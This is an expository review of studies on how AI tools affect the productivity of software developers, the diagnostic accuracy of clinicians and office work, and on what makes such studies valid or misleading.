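METR began a second trial in August 2025, with the AI agents that developers had started to use. An agent edits files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes with little supervision. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

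METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. It was also hard to tell how long some tasks had taken, because some developers did other things while an agent worked.

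Suppose a developer spends half the week on tasks that AI shortens by 60% and half on tasks where it makes no difference. AI would save 30% of the week, but if the developer submits only tasks of the second kind, the trial will show no saving. Reweighting can't correct this, because the trial has no results for the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, uses assumptions in place of those results and estimates a speedup of about 20%, with values that its author chose to favour AI.

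METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates and that AI helps developers more now than in early 2025. Its conversations with participants support this, though its first trial is a reason to be cautious about developers' accounts of their own speed. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster can't settle whether AI helps more now, because the two intervals overlap and the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks had all changed. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, nevertheless found people posting that the new research showed an 18% productivity boost. They had taken the estimate for ten developers and left out METR's warning.

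METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and assigning AI access by developer instead of by task. Another option is to return to set tasks. Letting developers choose their own work made the first trial realistic, but in the second it let them leave out the most relevant tasks. Researchers interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describe trouble keeping comparison groups from using AI.

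### Agents inside companies and on GitHub

The largest recent studies of agents did not use random assignment. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft engineers after the company began a wide rollout of two agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. They selected engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026, and used the work of colleagues who never did to predict how many pull requests these adopters would have completed without the agents. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters completed 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

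As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead of their colleagues, but it can't rule out something that began in January, such as a new project that gave people both more to write and a reason to try an agent. The colleagues still had older AI tools in their editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools, whereas METR compared using AI with working unaided. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that they work for a company that sells AI tools, and that many small pull requests count for more than a few large ones in their measure.

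A second study followed the work further, through to release and use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who took up AI tools with others. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents and by 180% with autonomous ones. The gains shrank at each stage before release. In four app marketplaces, the study found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the steps that people still have to do. The review that used up most of the time saved on drafts in the hypothetical case would be one such step.

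Quartz (2026) clearly reported how the increases shrank for the second generation of tools: 741% in lines of code, 65% in code submitted for review and 20% in releases. But it also described the 40%, 140% and 180% as increases in code submitted for review, which contradicts the 65%. A reader could come away thinking the effect was more than twice its actual size.

### Lining the studies up

| Study | People | Task | Tool | Setting | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
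|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One toy server | Copilot, 2022 | Alone, paid for speed | Time −56% (−89% to −21%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One complex exercise | Google's own tools, 2024 | Company experiment | Time −21% (wide) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their jobs | Copilot, 2022–23 | Three employers | Pull requests +26% (about +6% to +46%) |
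| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source experts | 246 of their own | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Projects they knew well | Time +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| METR, returning developers | 10 of the same experts | Their own, some withheld | Agents, from August 2025 | Their own projects | Time −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR, new developers | 47 open-source developers | Their own, some withheld | Agents, from August 2025 | More varied projects | Time −4% (−15% to +9%) |
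| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Active Microsoft engineers | Their jobs | Agents, 2026 | One employer, not randomised | Pull requests +24% (+15% to +34%) |

Developers' experience is a promising explanation for the slowdown in the first METR trial. Weaker tools can't explain it, because METR's developers had much more capable AI than the freelancers of 2022. Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both found signs that less experienced developers gained more, which fits with METR's experts gaining least. At Microsoft in 2026, though, the gains were largest among both the newest and the longest-serving engineers, so the effect of experience, if there is one, isn't simple.

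The choice of outcome measure could also explain some of the disagreement. Becker and colleagues object to counting pull requests, since developers can split the same work into more of them. Measuring time has the opposite problem, because developers who do more thorough work with AI will look slower. In the METR trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against extra work as the explanation for the slowdown.

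Chance may have contributed too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting a new causal claim only if its p-value is below 0.005, meaning that a difference at least as large would arise less than once in 200 trials of a tool with no effect. The toy server result meets this threshold, with a p-value of 0.0017. Judging by their published margins of error, the combined company result has a p-value of about 0.01 and METR's slowdown about 0.03, so neither meets it. The toy server exercise is the least like ordinary work but has the strongest statistical result of the three, partly because everyone did the same task.

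No comparison of these rows can isolate one cause. The people, task, tool, setting and definition of "finished" all differ between the first row and the fourth. The difference in results could be due entirely to familiarity with the code or entirely to the size of the projects. A bank whose programmers have maintained the same large system for a decade should probably take METR's first trial seriously, even though it had only 16 developers. But the tools in that trial are nearly two years old, and the bank would have to guess how much of the slowdown was due to them.

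An experiment could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Bennett et al. (2026) have registered a plan for one in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. Although the study has "field experiment" in its title, participants will work on tasks that the researchers set and score, with or without AI. For some tasks, the requirements will arrive as an interview transcript, as they might from a client who is still undecided about what to ask for. If AI helps less with those tasks, the researchers will have measured the effect of one feature of ordinary work, which is possible only because they control the others.

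## Medical AI on simulated cases and in clinics

Researchers have tested medical AI on written cases with no doctor involved, on written cases with doctors or members of the public using it, and in clinics with patients. As in the programming studies, the tools and participants change from one study to the next, so comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of realism. But the more realistic studies measure things that the others leave out, such as whether a doctor opens the software.

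### The model without a doctor

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates eight studies that compared AI systems with doctors. The AI scored higher in all eight. Most of the studies used invented patients or cleaned-up case histories, and the comment warns that such results do not establish that the systems are safe or effective with patients.

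A case history already contains much of a doctor's work, because someone had to decide which symptoms to record. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) argues that an evaluation which supplies all the findings at once can overstate a model's competence. Such an evaluation can't show whether the model would have ordered unnecessary tests or settled on a diagnosis too early.

Microsoft designed its MAI-DxO study, which *Science* published in October 2026, to avoid this problem. MAI-DxO is a system that guides a language model through a diagnosis step by step. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the procedure. The system receives a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case report. When the system commits to a diagnosis, another program scores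 that diagnosis against the true one on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct.

If the case report doesn't include a test that the system orders, the gatekeeper generates a fictional but realistic result. This is sensible, because answering "not available" would reveal that the original doctors hadn't thought the test worthwhile. But the gatekeeper is still much more helpful than a patient, because it works from a report written after the case was solved, whereas a patient may forget details such as when the pain started.

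Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians. Microsoft's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), also reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians on more typical emergency cases. The system's lead was therefore 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and 33 on the more typical ones.

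The physicians' scores depend partly on what Microsoft let them do. In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of cases, while 21 American and British doctors diagnosed 20%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that these doctors were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or ask a colleague or specialist. The physicians in the *Science* version had reference materials, which may be why they scored higher, but MAI-DxO's score also changed slightly, so something else must have differed too.

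The restrictions are fair for comparing what a doctor and a machine can each work out alone, but they are a poor basis for claiming that the machine would do better than a hospital, where a baffled generalist would call a specialist. No physician in the comparison used MAI-DxO, so the scores don't show how well a doctor would do with its help. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its recommendations with those of doctors on hospital cases instead of simulated ones. That comparison alone won't show whether patients benefit, because that also depends on someone acting on the recommendations.

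Other researchers have made the patient more realistic. Tu and colleagues (2025), whose study is one of the eight in the *Nature Medicine* table, hired actors to play patients. Google's system ranked the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases, and primary-care physicians did so in 66%. Everyone communicated by typing, which is normal for a chatbot but was unfamiliar to the physicians. Actors can be vague or anxious in ways that a case report can't, which should have favored the physicians, but typing probably took away some of that advantage.

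Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on 76 cases from an emergency room. Working from text alone, the model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for physicians, a difference of nine patients. Arjun Manrai, a senior researcher on the study, said that the model had eclipsed their physician baselines on virtually every benchmark. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) presents the results as a case for prospective clinical trials, which follow patients from the start of their care. This is a more careful conclusion than saying the model is ready for use.

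A high diagnostic score also doesn't fully measure whether advice is safe. NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, tests whether a model's recommendations could hurt the patient. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that, across 31 models, the potential for severe harm occurred in up to 22.2% of cases. Scores on tests of medical knowledge were only moderately correlated with safety.

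### People who use a model on written cases

The largest drop from a model's score to its users' scores comes from *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and told them to imagine being ill. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

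When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the people without a chatbot. Some users left out important symptoms, and others got a good suggestion from the chatbot but didn't use it in their answer.

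Chang and colleagues found the same kind of loss with exam questions, but it was much smaller. One likely reason is that their participants only had to pass on a complete question. People describing symptoms must first decide which ones matter, and that takes some of the medical knowledge they hoped to get from the chatbot. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but found that these did not predict how people would fail.

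Their study was still a simulation, because nobody in it was ill. Someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. All three models date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about how well people do with chatbots in late 2026. It is much stronger evidence against using a model's score alone to predict how well its users will do.

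Doctors know which symptoms to mention, so they might be expected to lose less. The table gives scores from three of the studies in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, two by Goh and colleagues and one by McDuff and colleagues.

| Study | Written cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Six, on diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
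| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Five, on choosing care | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 302, from a journal | 44% | 52% | 59% |

In the first study, doctors with GPT-4 scored barely higher than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than both groups. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone. The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row. The two studies by Goh and colleagues also tested dozens of doctors on only five or six cases, a weakness Brunswik would have recognised.

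### Faster answers about three rare diseases

In the ALLIANCE trial (2026), Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with the European CE mark that allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each read three case histories from published reports. The patients had Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever, which are all rare. The physicians first tried to diagnose the cases unaided, then tried again with help. Half of them, chosen at random, could use Prof. Valmed. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

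| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis ranked first, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The physicians with Prof. Valmed took less than half as long and were about as accurate. Their lead in the third row could easily be due to chance. When the researchers tested Prof. Valmed alone, it also ranked the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, so the physicians did no better than the software. The researchers suspected that many of the physicians relied on it too much.

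Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) presents these results as evidence of what happens when AI is "integrated into real clinical workflows". The trial had no patients, and only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists. A physician who suspects Cogan syndrome would normally examine the patient's eyes, order tests and perhaps change the diagnosis a week later. The trial can't show whether AI would still save 112 seconds with these steps included, or whether the physician would use that time for the patient.

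The study does show that physicians' confidence can rise more than their accuracy, a risk that clinics should take seriously. Before they had help, physicians in the Prof. Valmed group gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 39%, and 22% were right. With help, their confidence rose to 57% and their accuracy to 33%. The other group followed the same pattern, so the software wasn't the only cause. In a clinic, an overconfident doctor might cancel a test that would have exposed a mistake, but the study couldn't measure this because the physicians had no tests to cancel.

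A trial by some of the same researchers found nearly the opposite. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They were also slower, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287. Students may have had more to learn from a model, or may have spent longer checking it. The two trials also used different software, so neither result establishes the general effect of AI on diagnosis in rheumatology.

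### The laboratory effect in mammography

None of these trials can show how the same doctors would have handled the same cases at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) made that comparison for mammography in *The "Laboratory" Effect*. Nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. For each radiologist, the researchers compared the laboratory and clinic decisions about whether to call a woman back for further tests.

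On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. The laboratory study therefore understated their skill and exaggerated the differences between them. It didn't involve AI, but developers often test AI for mammography in the same way, by asking radiologists to reread old images with and without it. If unaided radiologists perform worse in the laboratory than in the clinic, the software has more room to improve their performance. But the laboratory setting might equally lower their performance with the software, in which case the measured improvement could be about right.

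The surroundings probably aren't the main cause. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 readings at the radiologists' own workplaces, and found no significant difference overall. In both places the radiologists knew they were taking a test. Gur and colleagues compared a test with decisions that affected women's care. That is closer to a difference in what the task means to participants, which Berkowitz and Donnerstein thought mattered more than how the setting looks.

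The number of cancers in a test set may matter too. In a typical example, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, used 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Researchers include this many because a natural sample of 200 would contain only one or two cancers. But finding cancers so often may change how a radiologist reads every mammogram in the set.

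### Screening more than 100,000 women

A large Swedish trial tested AI in the mammography screening service itself (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, *The Lancet*). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas for them (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*). The trial therefore tested both the software and a new way of organising the radiologists' work.

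The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors later diagnose, either between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was not worse by more than a set margin.

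Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Radiologists in the AI group also had fewer mammograms to read.

These figures show how unusual a typical test set is. If screening finds 80.5% of cancers and the remaining 19.5% amount to 1.55 per 1,000 women, there are about 8 cancers per 1,000 in total. The test set that Molins and colleagues used had 150 per 1,000, nearly 20 times as many.

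This changes how often a recall is correct. Among 1,000 women in the Swedish AI group, radiologists would correctly recall about 6 with cancer and needlessly recall about 15 without it, so roughly 30% of recalls would be correct. With the same accuracy on the test set's 200 mammograms, they would correctly recall 24 women and needlessly recall 2 or 3, so about 90% would be correct. In Brunswik's terms, a recall is a much better cue to cancer in the test set than in the clinic. Participants working with the test set could learn to trust the software's warnings far more than a screening service should.

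The Swedish result is strong evidence for using this software in a service like the one that tested it. It is less informative about countries where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading for the software to save. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the product as Transpara version 1.7.0, and a buyer today may be offered a later version. Counting interval cancers required a two-year wait, so the software was older by the time the results appeared.

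### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on language models in ordinary care comes from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They ran a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat most of the patients, typed their notes into an electronic record as usual. For 52 of the 103 officers, chosen at random, GPT-4o read the notes as they typed and offered advice without being asked. The officers were free to ignore it.

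Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the notes were written with AI. The odds were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Studies of written cases normally measure only this kind of outcome, since they also have experts score written answers.

Agweyu and colleagues found that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. In one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 patients and officers without it saw 24, while in another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the difference in raw percentages partly reflects that. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per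 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

Several things could explain why better notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Most of the patients would have recovered anyway, so better care could change little. Penda Health already audited its officers' work, so there may have been fewer mistakes to prevent than elsewhere. The AI may also have improved the notes more than the care. For example, officers with AI did not prescribe antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever any more often than officers without it, and the trial found no clear improvement in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

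The officers didn't always take good advice either. The software showed a red alert for anything in the notes that it classed as wrong or dangerous. The experts examined 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought 716 of these 1,000 decisions were unjustified. They may have been too harsh, since an officer who has met the patient can know things that aren't in the notes. Still, participants in a study who are told to consult an AI and given nothing else to do would be unlikely to leave so much good advice unused.

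Unlike in the ALLIANCE trial, the AI did not save time here. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and visits with AI tended to be slightly longer. An officer still has to listen to the patient and examine them, and also has the AI's advice to read. The AI did seem to save money, since spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient and running the model cost about 4 cents. The running cost excludes building and maintaining the system.

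### An emergency department over four weeks

A one-hour study can't measure whether people would tire of a tool or stop using it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes four weeks of using SHAKED, a system that combines several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. The study followed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical tests of AI.

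Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises results for 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the AI system SHAKED. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance.

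The odds that a doctor would open the software also fell by 28% with each additional hour on duty. If a doctor has a 60% chance of opening it for a patient at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5), the chance falls to about 29% after four hours (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.40) and about 10% after eight. A simulated study run early in a shift would have missed nearly all of this decline.

Yesil's explanation, exhaustion, is plausible, but the hours alone can't establish it. The department may also get busier later in a shift, or the doctors may by then be following up patients whose problems they already understand. The fall from week to week could have another cause, such as curiosity wearing off. The remedy depends on the cause, since a simpler screen might help a tired doctor but wouldn't do much for one who has concluded that the advice is rarely needed.

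Low use may be one reason the length of stay didn't change, since the system can't help patients whose doctors never open it. Another may be that patients in an emergency department spend much of their time waiting for a bed or a scan, and advice to the doctor can't shorten those waits. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* was a pilot study, so its figures may not be typical of emergency departments.

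### What a photograph leaves out

Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, argue for more realistic studies by criticising their own. They had built DoctOral-AI, which classifies photographs of mouth sores as cancers, ulcers or injuries. Ten dental specialists diagnosed a series of photographs with two versions of the software. The researchers wanted to compare the versions, but came to find the participants' complaints about the study more useful than the scores.

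Participants complained that a photograph is only part of the evidence. A senior clinician said, "I see the patient and consider several other factors", and mentioned braces, smoking and age. Participants also said that they would consult an AI only about difficult cases, whereas the study made them judge one photograph after another. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such uninterrupted series may encourage people to rely on AI too much. If so, the study format could be causing some of the overreliance that researchers find in the laboratory. Turchi and colleagues also note that accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, although missing a cancer is far worse than sending someone with an ulcer for a needless test.

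We can't tell from ten people's comments how much any of this changes a study's results. But the specialists' prediction about selective use fits what happened with SHAKED. Yesil reports that the odds of doctors using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which he interprets as a preference for help with complex decisions. Doctors who use a tool only for hard cases will benefit from it differently than participants who have to use it for every case.

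Defenders of simulation usually say that it is safer and lets researchers test rare cases. A researcher who wants to know whether doctors notice bad advice can plant some in an invented case, but can't knowingly give it to someone treating a patient. In the Kenyan trial, only 11 of the 1,000 alerts that the experts reviewed fell into the worst category, so a study that relied on natural mistakes would take a long time to collect enough of them. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death or a hospital stay. Simulation also made it possible to give 82 physicians the same patient with Cogan syndrome, which no clinic could have done.

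This is a good argument for testing dangerous mistakes and rare diseases in simulation first. It doesn't justify leaving out context, because a simulated patient can also have an age and a smoking habit. Turchi and colleagues recommend studying doctors at work over longer periods, but they don't ask researchers to give up simulation. They also recommend fuller case descriptions that include a patient's history even when the AI sees only the photograph.

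Fuller cases would also let researchers measure how much the missing context matters. They could show some dentists only the photographs and give others the patients' histories as well, with the same AI advice for everyone. If the dentists with histories rejected more of the AI's mistakes, the photograph-only study would have exaggerated overreliance. The choice of dentists would matter too. Turchi and colleagues developed DoctOral-AI for remote areas and humanitarian missions with few specialists, but tested it on specialists, who probably know better than its intended users what to ask a patient.

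## What field studies still leave unknown

The researchers in Kenya learned things they could not have learned from written cases, such as how often clinical officers ignored good advice. Economists often think the results of such studies also generalize more widely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) considers laboratory experiments strong on internal validity and says field experiments offer "greater external validity" because they capture behaviour at work. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a field study takes place in someone else's workplace, so a bank manager who reads it still has to judge whether its findings apply to the bank.

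### A single employer

A result from one company may depend on that company's training, managers and software, however many people take part. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with seven AI applications at one online retailer, ranging from 30,000 to as many as 13 million subjects. Chance is a minor concern with samples this large if the question is about that retailer, but the study still covers only one company if the question is about retailers in general.

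*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much use of the same AI tool can differ between employers. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave randomly chosen workers access to M365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. About half of the 7,137 participants got access. Those workers used it in 41% of weeks on average, but the average at individual firms ranged from 6.3% to 75%.

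A worker's firm alone accounted for about 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's previous use of email, meetings and documents accounted for about 12%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain much of the difference between firms, but they couldn't measure either. If they had studied only one of these firms, they might have concluded that workers hardly use the tool, or that they use it most weeks. All 66 firms were large and keen to adopt the tool early, so use at a small lender might fall outside the range they found.

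### Volunteers

In workplace studies too, relying on volunteers can make a tool look better than it is. The tool can also look worse than it is if some people refuse to take part, as in METR's second trial, where some developers would not give up AI for half their tasks.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (UK Department for Business and Trade, 2025) tried to reduce this problem. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and about 30% to randomly chosen staff, then asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week. Only 32% returned one, and 72% of those who did were satisfied with the tool. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the volunteers and the randomly chosen staff, so the department treated the answers as representative but warned that it might have missed other biases.

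Random selection helps much less if most of the people selected don't reply. If 72% of the 32% who answered were satisfied, the share among everyone selected could be anywhere from 23% to 91%. The true figure is probably nowhere near either extreme, but the diaries aren't enough to confirm that.

### Being watched

People may also work differently because they know someone is studying them, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. The department asked staff to keep a diary of each task they had used Copilot for, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. Staff who have to fill in such a diary have a reason to try Copilot on tasks they would normally do without it.

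The analysts allowed for part of this. If someone did a task only because they had Copilot, or threw away what it produced, they counted the time as a loss. Because they were concerned about bias in the diaries, they also watched six users and five non-users at work. Observation didn't rely on people's own estimates, but the observer's presence could change how they worked. The evaluation did not measure the size of the diary bias or the observer's effect.

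Expectations cause a related problem. In a drug trial, patients needn't know whether they got the drug or a placebo, but office workers will almost certainly know whether they are using a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues point out that some of the measured effect may therefore come from what people expect of AI. That isn't always an error, since staff at the bank will have expectations too, though they may be different ones.

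### Comparison groups that already use AI

If a report takes ten hours without AI and eight with a new tool, the tool saves 20%. But if half the comparison group quietly uses a chatbot that works equally well, that group averages nine hours, and the measured saving is only one hour in nine, or 11%.

Some workers in Dillon and colleagues' comparison group obtained Copilot licences anyway. The researchers knew who had a licence, so they could adjust for this. But they didn't know who used other AI, and most workers could use tools such as ChatGPT, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding Copilot to whatever tools people already had.

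The 11% in the example may be the more useful figure for a bank whose staff already use chatbots, but it would be too low for a bank that bans them. Researchers can block websites or hand out restricted laptops to keep the comparison group away from AI, but people who can't open ordinary websites are no longer doing their ordinary work. Some experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants can admit they used AI and researchers can exclude their data.

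### Colleagues who share the tool

A trial will underestimate the benefit if workers with Copilot forward its email summaries to colleagues without it. It can overestimate the benefit if workers with Copilot produce longer documents that slow down the colleagues who have to read them. At the online retailer, AI could affect other customers less directly, by changing what some customers bought and therefore the search results that everyone else saw.

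We can learn little from the Copilot trial about how meetings might change if a whole department had the tool, because the typical participant had only one close colleague with it. Regular users spent less time on email, which they could reorganise alone, but no less time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues think that changing meetings requires agreement from colleagues, few of whom had Copilot. The half of the sample with more Copilot-using colleagues didn't change their habits significantly more than the other half, but even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had the tool on average.

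### Models that change during a study

One expert told Paskov and colleagues about a cybersecurity experiment. When the researchers began planning it, the model could run code and install software, but after an update it refused far more often. The expert warned that if an update went unnoticed during a three-month study, researchers would be "comparing apples and oranges".

An update during a study causes fewer problems if everyone gets it at once. If a tool saves 10% of working time for six weeks and, after an update, 30% for the next six, a trial with a comparison group throughout will correctly measure an average saving of 20%, although neither version saves that amount. If only some users get the new version at first, and the researchers don't know which, they can't separate the effect of the version from differences between the users.

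A supplier could prevent updates during a study by keeping one version of the tool available throughout. The results would be easier to interpret, but the supplier might have withdrawn that version by the time anyone read them. A six-month study in an office is more realistic than an hour in a laboratory, but the tool is much more likely to be updated during it.

### Users whose skill grows

Another expert expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first but perhaps a good deal after six months of learning. Some evidence supports this. In a March report on conversations with its chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points for the same kinds of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for factors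 such as country and choice of model.

However, Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. The company also acknowledges that early users may have been different from the start, and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 60 of 100 new users succeed 70% of the time and the other 40 succeed 50% of the time, for an average of 62%. If half of the less successful group leaves, the average rises to 65% even though nobody has improved.

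Use doesn't always grow with time either. In the Copilot trial, the share of workers using it each week peaked at 55% when they first got access and settled at around 37% in the last two months. A study of only the first month would have overestimated later use, and could still have underestimated what the remaining users would learn to do with the tool.

### Sixteen experts on sixteen studies

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 about studies that measure how much AI improves people's performance. The experts discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. Samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Six studies concerned biology, and seven examined whether AI could help someone cause serious harm. Three studies will probably never be made public because of commercial or security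 concerns.

The researchers grouped the problems that the experts described according to the kind of validity each problem mainly threatens. Their report includes nine types of remedy, and most of them are in the table.

| Problem | Validity threatened | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The study and the decision concern different questions | External | Shared tasks, chosen with advice from decision-makers |
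| The tasks cover only some ways to reach a goal | Construct | Shared task libraries |
| The comparison group lacks tools people normally have | Construct | Standard comparison conditions |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | External | Studying a phased rollout |
| Participants differ in skill with AI | Internal, external | Training, or grouping people by skill |
| The model changes | Construct, internal | Fixed versions |
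| AI or its benefits reach the comparison group | Internal | Monitoring, separation or an amnesty |
| Expectations affect behaviour | Internal, external | Statistical analysis afterwards |
| Secrecy keeps details out of reports | External | Advisory boards and restricted access |
| Results are hard to compare over time | External | Fixed versions and standard comparisons |

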